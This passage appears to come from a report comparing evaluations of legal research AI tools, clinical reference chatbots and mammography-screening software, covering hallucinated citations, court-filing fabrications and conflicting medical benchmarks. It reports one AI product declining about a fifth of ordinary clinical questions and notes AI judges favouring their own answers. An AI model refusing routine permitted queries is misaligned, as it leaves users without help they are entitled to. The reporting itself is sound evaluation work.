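In other answers, the search worked but the model misread the result. Westlaw's tool stated that under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a company's promise to its users as the court's ruling.

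The citator may have made some errors harder to notice. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out any that the citator had red-flagged, which would have given the lawyer the outdated rule without the warning.

A lawyer can spot an invented case in seconds by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support a claim. A working link may also make the claim look already checked. This is a milder form of the problem that Relins and Birks described in police summaries, because the lawyer at least knows which document to read.

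### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main tool. Thomson Reuters objected in its *AI on Trial* that it had not designed Ask Practical Law AI for research into statutes and court decisions, and had built it to decline questions outside its guides. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), the researchers replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers added the tool to the study.

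The objection about intended purpose is fair for the incomplete answers, since a bounded product should decline questions it can't answer. It is a weaker defence of the 17% that contained false or unsupported statements, because the tool should have declined those questions.

After the Westlaw results were released, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. He suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they made the questions difficult and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use.

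Both results could be right. If a tool failed on 5% of routine questions and 33% of hard ones, and 82% of customers' questions were routine, it would fail on about 10% overall. Only the vendors know the real mix. A lawyer may also care most about the hard questions, since those take longest to research without help.

In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis wrote that it did not promise perfection, only that every linked citation was free of hallucination. It added that a second-generation tool had already addressed many of the problems. But a link proves only that a document exists, so a citation can meet the company's promise and still mislead a lawyer. For example, when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided.

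Magesh and colleagues also point out that all these products are hard to evaluate because they accept any legal question, and that tools for specific, well-defined legal tasks may be far easier to test. A legal research tool has a bounded library but accepts a nearly unlimited range of questions, so it gets only part of the testing advantage that people claim for narrow tools.

### A trial with law students

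A lawyer can correct a tool's answer before using it, so the finished work may differ from the answer. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the experiment with two newer kinds of system. Vincent AI, a legal product from vLex, uses RAG to answer from legal sources. OpenAI's o1-preview is a general-purpose model that reasons in steps before it answers. Upper-level law students worked on six tasks with Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI. The tasks included drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Empirical Economics of AI's catalogue entry,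 *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, lists 127 students for the 2025 version of the study.

Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity, the amount of work done in a given time, by a statistically significant 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The earlier working paper, also titled *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave separate ranges of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. These ranges overlap so much that neither system clearly raised productivity more.

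o1-preview deepened students' analysis, while Vincent AI improved their work without introducing more hallucinations. vLex's *Ready for Primetime*, the vendor's own account, reports that the researchers found substantially fewer hallucinations in work students did with Vincent AI than with o1-preview.

This is better evidence for the legal product than a test of raw answers, because it concerns errors that remained in the work students handed in. But it can't separate the effect of Vincent AI's library from that of its underlying model, and experienced lawyers might catch errors that students miss. Neither OpenAI nor vLex funded the trial, though both gave the students free access.

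Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining legal sources with a reasoning model could bring larger gains than either alone. Vendors soon moved toward this combination. When Thomson Reuters (2025) launched CoCounsel Legal that August, it described advanced reasoning models and legal content as essential to such a product.

### Legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers on the same questions

By 2025, general-purpose chatbots could also search for information. *VLAIR*, published by the testing company Vals AI in October 2025, compared three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with a version of ChatGPT that searched the web by default. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with model answers, and the testers later dropped one question because it contained an error. Practising lawyers answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI.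 Lawyers and law librarians then marked all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They led ChatGPT by six points on sources, which adds only 2.4 points to the overall score.

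A lawyer who wants to quickly understand an unfamiliar rule may hardly notice the 2.4-point difference, but one preparing a court filing might reasonably give sources much more weight than 40%.

An accuracy score of 80% can include many answers with errors, because markers gave each answer up to three points for accuracy and an answer with minor mistakes could still earn two. If 40 of 100 answers earned three points and the other 60 earned two, the average would be 80% even though most of the answers had some fault. Subtracting the Vals score from 100 therefore does not give a figure that can be compared with the hallucination rates of 2024.

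The lawyers scored lower partly because they tended to write short, direct answers, which lost points for leaving out details in the law firms' model answers. They still beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised these as finance terms and scored 100%, while the AI products scored between 3% and 80%, with some losing points because they took the question to be about property sales.

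A larger limitation is that neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so the results don't show how ChatGPT compares with the most widely used legal databases. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and the vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier study chose not to be in this one. Vals AI also had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

The test didn't allow follow-up questions, and each prompt named the kind of law to search, such as federal case law. In practice, a lawyer might notice a doubtful citation and ask for a better one, or might not know at first which state's law applied. The test also excluded the legal products' special workflows, including any that would search all 50 states. This probably put those products at a disadvantage, since such features are part of what their customers pay for.

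### What the database adds

The results on sources suggest that a legal database helps by supplying documents a model may not find on its own. Vals AI asked where to find the limits on campaign contributions for 2025 and 2026. All the legal products answered correctly, although some cited a weaker source than the official notice. ChatGPT didn't attempt an answer and suggested checking official websites. It could have copied the limits from the notice, but it had not found the notice.

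Web search narrows the gap because many statutes and court decisions are free online. ChatGPT did better than the legal products on sources for one type of question, which required the latest information. For example, Vals AI asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial help. Colorado had just repealed its law, which left Maryland and New York. ChatGPT identified both, while none of the legal products gave a complete answer. But ChatGPT cited only an article, so a lawyer would still have had to find the statutes.

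Open search also brings in unreliable material. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A closed legal library would not have contained that case, but a model connected to the library could still have misdescribed a real case.

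General chatbots can now use legal libraries too. CourtListener is a free database of court decisions run by the non-profit Free Law Project. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that users can connect it to several popular assistants, which then look up real cases. Midpage is also available through ChatGPT. Once a chatbot can search the same decisions as a legal product, the product's main remaining advantages are its citator, any non-public material, and search software designed for law.

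Citators are harder to replace than the decisions themselves. Commercial ones come with paid subscriptions, and in November 2026 the Free Law Project was still building and testing a free one. Citators also rate whole decisions, so a good rating doesn't show that a particular sentence in an answer is still true. In an early trial that Magesh and colleagues left out of their results, Lexis+ AI explained abortion law using a real decision that no court had overturned, and the citator marked it as good law. But the answer relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older case that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

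Access to real cases doesn't guarantee a good argument. In 2026 the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs using court records from CourtListener, and in part of the test the models could search for case law. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator can catch decisions that have been set aside, but noticing a needless concession takes someone who knows the client and the case.

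### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but according to Hicks more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 confirmed and suspected cases by October.

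The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large. Lawyers' use of AI was probably growing at the same time. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of junior staff on summer placements at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If that growth is typical, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing may have fallen faster than the number of cases.

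Part of the decline may disappear as more decisions are found. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Yet Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older cases later, and the counts for the latest quarters could rise in the same way.

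The database can't show whether legal products are safer than chatbots, because courts usually don't record which tool a lawyer used. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined 587 US entries involving lawyers and found a named tool in only 117. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product for lawyers. Nobody can calculate error rates from these counts without knowing how many lawyers use each tool. But the counts do show that a firm can't prevent the problem just by banning ChatGPT. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 case, a lawyer admitted to using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted legal companies.

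The errors that reach courts are also changing. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a US appeals court observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. These resemble the mistakes that Magesh and colleagues found in the legal products two years earlier.

A much simpler tool can catch most invented cases, whichever system produced them. The Free Law Project's citation checker compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags any it can't find. A law firm could run it on every brief before filing. The lawyer would still have to read the cases it finds to know whether they support the argument.

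## Clinical reference tools compared with general models

Doctors have similar products, which connect a language model to a medical library. OpenEvidence, the best known in the United States, uses peer-reviewed journals to answer typed questions. It is free to doctors and carries advertising, partly from drug companies. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC News report that about 65% of US doctors used it in a single month. UpToDate Expert AI offers much the same service to subscribers to UpToDate, a long-established reference work. Both tools accept any medical question and leave the decision to the doctor. They are narrow products because of their sources and intended users.

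In June 2026 two studies compared clinical reference tools with general-purpose models. One found the general-purpose models clearly better, and the other found OpenEvidence better on every measure.

### The hospital study

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, ran the study in which general models did better. The first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used two public tests. The final paper, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, used newer general models and added a test based on real questions from doctors.

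The first public test used 500 multiple-choice questions sampled from MedQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also beat OpenEvidence, which scored 89.6%, and UpToDate Expert AI, which scored 88.4%. The second test used 500 prompts sampled from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Each conversation has marking criteria based on physicians' opinions, and AI models judge how many of the criteria an answer meets.

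For the third test, the researchers took 100 queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. They also included the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, each answer was scored by three of them, from 1 to 4, for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

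| System | HealthBench | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |
| Google's AI summaries | Not tested | 3.27 |

Each of the 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But they did not flag significantly more harmful or invented content in any one system's answers. OpenEvidence had the lowest average clarity score, 2.84. Some physicians left notes on weak answers, and 13 of their 18 complaints about disorganised writing concerned OpenEvidence.

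UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models declined 1% to 3%. This may explain much of its low average score of 3.17. If every refusal received the lowest mark, 1, the answers it did give averaged (3.17 − 0.19)/0.81, or about 3.7, which is about the same as the general models. If the physicians marked refusals less harshly, the answers themselves account for more of the gap. Even where declining is the right choice, a doctor who gets no answer to one question in five will probably look elsewhere.

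### What the peer reviewers objected to

One reviewer objected that OpenAI was involved in every stage of the HealthBench result. OpenAI built the benchmark, its GPT-4.1 model did all the marking in the first version, and its GPT-5 model came first. An AI judge may give higher marks to answers in the style its developer trains for.

The same reviewer raised the issue of benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions and answers. A high score may then reflect memorized answers rather than skill. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, so any of the models could have been trained on them. The reviewer also complained that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use. Hidden instructions and length limits on a website can change the answers.

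The researchers relied mainly on the real queries in their response, because nobody outside the hospital had seen them. They also replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models from different companies, and dropped statistics that treated two clinical tools and three general models as groups. They removed a claim that the distinction between clinical and general models might become "increasingly artificial". They couldn't fix the unequal access because the clinical tools had no public API. The reviewer still considered it circular to use the models being tested as judges, and the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence.

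After the judges changed, OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell from 74.3% in the first version to 62.6% in the final one, and UpToDate's fell from 75.2% to 61.3%. The researchers appear to have kept the tools' original answers for the public tests, since they reported repeating only the real queries in February 2026 and the MedQA scores did not change. If so, the new marking alone lowered each tool's score by 12 to 14 points. The general models led under both methods, but the size of their lead on HealthBench is not very informative.

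The final comparison on the public tests also compared clinical tools from autumn 2025 with general models from February 2026. OpenEvidence did better against models from the same period. In the first version, it was not significantly behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MedQA, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro beat it.

### The study with OpenEvidence's questions

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result with 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. They call this set Real-POCQi. Typical questions were what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass, or how soon after childbirth to repeat a blood-sugar test. An AI model lightly reworded each question to protect privacy.

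Each of the 149 physicians judged questions from their own specialty. They saw two unlabeled answers side by side and chose the better one on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, or called them equal. This produced 1,156 comparisons among OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

Feng and colleagues summarised each system's results as a win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence's win difference ranged from 25 points for accuracy to 39 for source quality. GPT-5.5 had the lowest win difference on all five measures, and no general model had a win difference significantly above zero on any measure.

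When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and the other 40.3% were ties. OpenEvidence therefore led by 30.3 points and won about three quarters of the comparisons in which the physician had a preference. But both answers in a pair might be correct, or both wrong, so these figures don't give an error rate for either system. Many of the preferences were also slight. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy lead over all three general models fell from 25 points to 10.

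Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and in the few where it was longer, its accuracy win difference rose from −23 to +2. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because its win difference was still +17 when its answer was shorter. Familiarity may have added to the lead but doesn't explain it either, since physicians without OpenEvidence accounts still gave it a 23-point lead for accuracy, compared with 34 points among those with accounts.

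The ratings reflect physicians' impressions more than checked facts. Physicians typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, including rating all five measures. In the main analysis they saw no citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality. They must have judged it from the text, perhaps from the guidelines and trials that an answer mentioned. When two physicians judged the same pair, their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-step scale 74% to 77% of the time. Ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time (13/25).

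In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 of OpenEvidence's citations and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the cited articles supported OpenEvidence's claims, which the legal research tools' citations often failed to do.

### Why the results differ

| | Hospital study | OpenEvidence study |
|---|---|---|
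| Source of the real queries | A hospital's private GPT system | OpenEvidence's users |
| Number of real queries | 100 | 620 |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians, with no reported matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
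| Method | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |

The obvious explanation is that each study drew its queries from users of one kind of product. Doctors learn which questions a tool answers well and take those questions to it, and a company tunes its product to the questions it receives. OpenEvidence had more opportunity to adapt to its users' questions than any general model did. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) adds that the hospital's queries were short and OpenEvidence's were far longer. That difference may be smaller than it sounds, because each of the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues printed is a single sentence or phrase.

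The source of the questions can't fully explain the conflicting results. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still led on all five measures, by 14 points for accuracy. In the hospital study, it trailed every general model on questions from the same collection. The two samples were different, but a more likely reason is that the studies marked answers differently. Under the HealthBench criteria, an answer earns credit for each expected item it includes, whereas a physician comparing two answers can prefer the one that deals better with the main point.

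AI judges influenced the disagreement less than the reviewers' objections might suggest. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude to repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally picked the same winner as the physicians but were much worse at ordering the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians and 0 means no relationship, GPT-5.5 scored −0.2, partly because it favoured its own answers. A panel of all three models scored −0.07, so combining judges from different companies does not reliably correct bias.

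AI judges do better when they only have to decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, compared an AI judge with three physicians on 1,296 such decisions. The AI's decisions matched the physicians' majority view 94.5% of the time, while individual physicians agreed with their colleagues 92.3% of the time on average. However, agreement on each criterion doesn't show that the criteria capture what doctors need.

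The studies also tested different versions of OpenEvidence, four months apart and through different channels. Using the website may have lowered its score in the hospital study, but most of its users also use the website. None of the general models in either study is still the latest version.

### Conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence accused the hospital researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for API access to power an in-house medical AI that would compete with its product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper and apologise publicly. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests under hospital and journal rules. The paper's first version disclosed that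 Oermann consulted for Google, whose model later came top on two of the three tests.

If the company's account is accurate, the researchers had a reason to want OpenEvidence to do badly. That motive wouldn't explain the ratings, because the 12 physicians who gave them didn't know which system they were rating. It could have influenced earlier choices, such as which 100 queries to include. Outsiders can't check those choices because the researchers released only sample questions.

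OpenEvidence was much more directly involved in the second study. According to Palmer, it approached the researchers three days after the hospital paper appeared, and they posted their results less than two weeks later. The company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and the 1.2% who completed the evaluation may not be typical.

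The researchers had no affiliation with OpenEvidence. They fixed the analysis in advance, and the statistician worked without knowing which system was which. They also published all the questions, answers and ratings, so readers can check the physicians' judgements. These steps guard against bias in the analysis more than in the selection of questions, which came from the company whose product won.

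Companies also tend to accept benchmarks selectively. OpenEvidence dismissed MedQA as contaminated, but it had earlier advertised a perfect score on US medical licensing questions. Kucharski asks in *Benchmark bickering* whether people would have called such an exam unrepresentative if the tool had done badly.

### The NOHARM benchmark

A third group of researchers, mainly at Stanford and Harvard, measured how often a system's advice could injure a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started with 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians then created 1,000 variants by changing details that should not affect the answer. For each case, specialists listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic. They listed 4,249 actions in total and gave each one three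 ratings of how much good or harm it could do.

A system makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out an important one. In the July 2026 revision, the four clinical tools tested (OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, AMBOSS and Glass Health) made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. The 20 general and medically trained models in the main comparison made such errors in 8.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

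More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. As with the police summaries, linked sources don't help a reader notice what an answer leaves out.

Part of the clinical tools' lead came from how completely they answer by default. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging complete advice improved the general models' results but worsened those of the clinical tools. The clinical tools still led as a group. They also lost less accuracy when irrelevant details of a case changed, which is evidence that they are more consistent.

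The companies had some chance to prepare. The researchers first typed 100 questions into clinical tools by hand and shared each company's results with it. They then published sample cases and the marking scheme, after which the four companies provided API access. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, disputed Doximity's score, complaining to Fortune that AI systems with perfect memories should not get "re-tests".

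Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by training two models on the public cases. Both became nearly perfect on those cases but not on the private ones. No system in the comparison showed that pattern, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. A company could still have adjusted its tool's general style to suit the marking scheme, for example by listing more follow-up steps.

AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reported that AMBOSS's product ranked first, and Doximity claimed the top rank for its own product. The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, so the results support neither claim. The comparison did not include UpToDate Expert AI.

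Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each. The physicians worked on two cases with conventional resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window and two with any tool they liked. They did better when AI was available, but they often left out good recommendations from the model and scored lower than many of the AI systems alone. The study doesn't show whether a clinical tool helps doctors more than a general chatbot, because physicians chose their own tools in the only condition that allowed both.

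NOHARM is better evidence on safety than either June study, because specialists defined the harmful actions instead of comparing how good two answers looked, and because it tested more systems. It supports using a clinical tool for advice on managing a patient, at least when the alternative is a general model with an ordinary prompt. It can't show how much of the advantage comes from the medical library, because the companies don't disclose which models and instructions their products use.

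### A later letter and a Chinese benchmark

In a letter later published in *Nature Medicine*, Brett Beaulieu-Jones and Shamim Nemati argued that the hospital study's limited benchmarks constrain its conclusions. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, the medical model Baichuan-M4 and eight general models on their benchmark of 1,536 items in Chinese. All ten correctly answered at least 97.5% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines. Such questions no longer distinguish the leading systems, which is another reason to give MedQA scores little weight.

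The other items required written answers, and OpenEvidence's rank depended on how much the question revealed. It came seventh on short scenarios that stated the clinical problem, but first, with 45% of the available points, on real laboratory reports where the system had to notice the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues gave points for naming a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the prompts didn't ask for one. A correct answer based on American guidance could lose those points, so the ranking may not hold in other countries. Still, the change in rank shows that a single set of questions can't settle which system is better, even when the same researchers use the same marking method.

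### The lack of evidence about patients

Neither of the June studies measured what happened to patients, and NOHARM estimated potential harm without following anyone's treatment. So these comparisons don't show that patients do better when their doctor uses one product instead of the other. Trials of general models with patients have begun.

A higher-rated answer may not lead to better care, because the doctor may already have known what to do, and a more complete answer can prompt unnecessary tests. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to general models, told Spichak that following every one of its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". Adam Rodman, a doctor who co-led the NOHARM research, uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for difficult cases. That approach is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

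Nadler suggests comparing rates of readmission, medical error and death across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Ethan Goh, who also co-led NOHARM, told Palmer that such a study is possible but would have to account for many other differences between the systems. A hospital that buys the newest AI tool may also have more specialists or healthier patients. Randomly assigning doctors to tools would deal with those differences, but the companies would probably have replaced the tested versions by the time the trial ended.

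## Breast-screening software and sepsis alerts

Breast-screening software has gone through the kind of randomised trial that clinical reference tools still lack. Its model, product and authority are all narrow. Sepsis alerts are also narrow on paper. A program reads a hospital patient's record and returns a risk score, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. But one of the most widely used sepsis models missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

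### One radiologist or two

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Very few scans show cancer, so most of this work is spent on scans of healthy women. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether software could reserve the second reading for the scans most likely to need it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading.

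In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas in the images, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests, but the software's score determined how many of them read each scan, and most scans had one reader instead of two.

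Transpara's maker sets the scores so that each covers about a tenth of screening scans. Out of 100 scans, 90 therefore need one reading and 10 need two. That makes 110 readings instead of 200, an expected fall of 45%. The measured fall was 44%.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
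| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 participants) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from the trial's final publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The other figures come from earlier analyses of the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

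An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because a programme could find more cancers overall and still miss the fast-growing ones. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% above the rate for standard reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The count was lower, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

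The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely change. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. The next screening would probably have found many of the other extra cancers, and finding them two years earlier may help. Some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

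Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they started, which are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

The trial covered one national programme and one product. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Researchers in Norway compared the trial's version of the software with a newer one and found that the share of screen-detected cancers scoring 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, a cancer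 that scores below 10 gets only one reader, so the newer version should send more cancers to two readers. But both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers.

### Screening in ordinary practice in Germany

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, tested another product, made by the Berlin company Vara, in routine use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites who could use the software, and reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

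Every scan still had two readers. The software tagged about 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before they began. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% of scans it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without any marks. The software showed an alert only if the radiologist called the scan normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and found 204 cancers as a result.

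Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but that difference may be due to chance.

These results are weaker evidence than the Swedish trial's because scans weren't assigned at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer. Some often read the scans tagged normal in it and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the comparison group ended up with more of the suspicious scans. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read in Vara's viewer or the usual software. Before the correction, the detection rates were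 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported difference depends on it. When the researchers tested the method on a dummy intervention, it correctly showed almost no effect.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. The rate of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious possibility in the German results than in the Swedish ones, and Eisemann and colleagues say they need two to three years of follow-up to judge it.

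Even so, two products used in different ways in two countries gave results in the same direction. Both programmes already had good measurements of how well radiologists did without AI, so any decline would have been visible.

### Why rare diseases produce false alarms

Breast screening needs a specificity close to 100% because so few of the women screened have cancer. If 60 of 10,000 women have it, screening with 80% sensitivity finds 48 and misses 12. With a specificity of 98.5%, 1.5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or about 149, get a false alarm. In total, about 197 women are recalled, and about one in four of them has cancer.

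The share of alarms that are right is called the positive predictive value. If *p* is the share of people who have the disease, it equals:

*p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

When *p* is small, specificity matters much more than most people expect. In the example, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% would find six more cancers, while lowering specificity by one percentage point, to 97.5%, would add about 99 false alarms.

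The same tool can also have a different positive predictive value in another place, because the disease may be more or less common there. If only 30 of the 10,000 women had cancer, screening would find 24 of them and still raise about 150 false alarms, so one recalled woman in seven would have cancer. A hospital can use the figure from another study only if its patients have the disease about as often as the patients in that study.

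### Epic's first sepsis model

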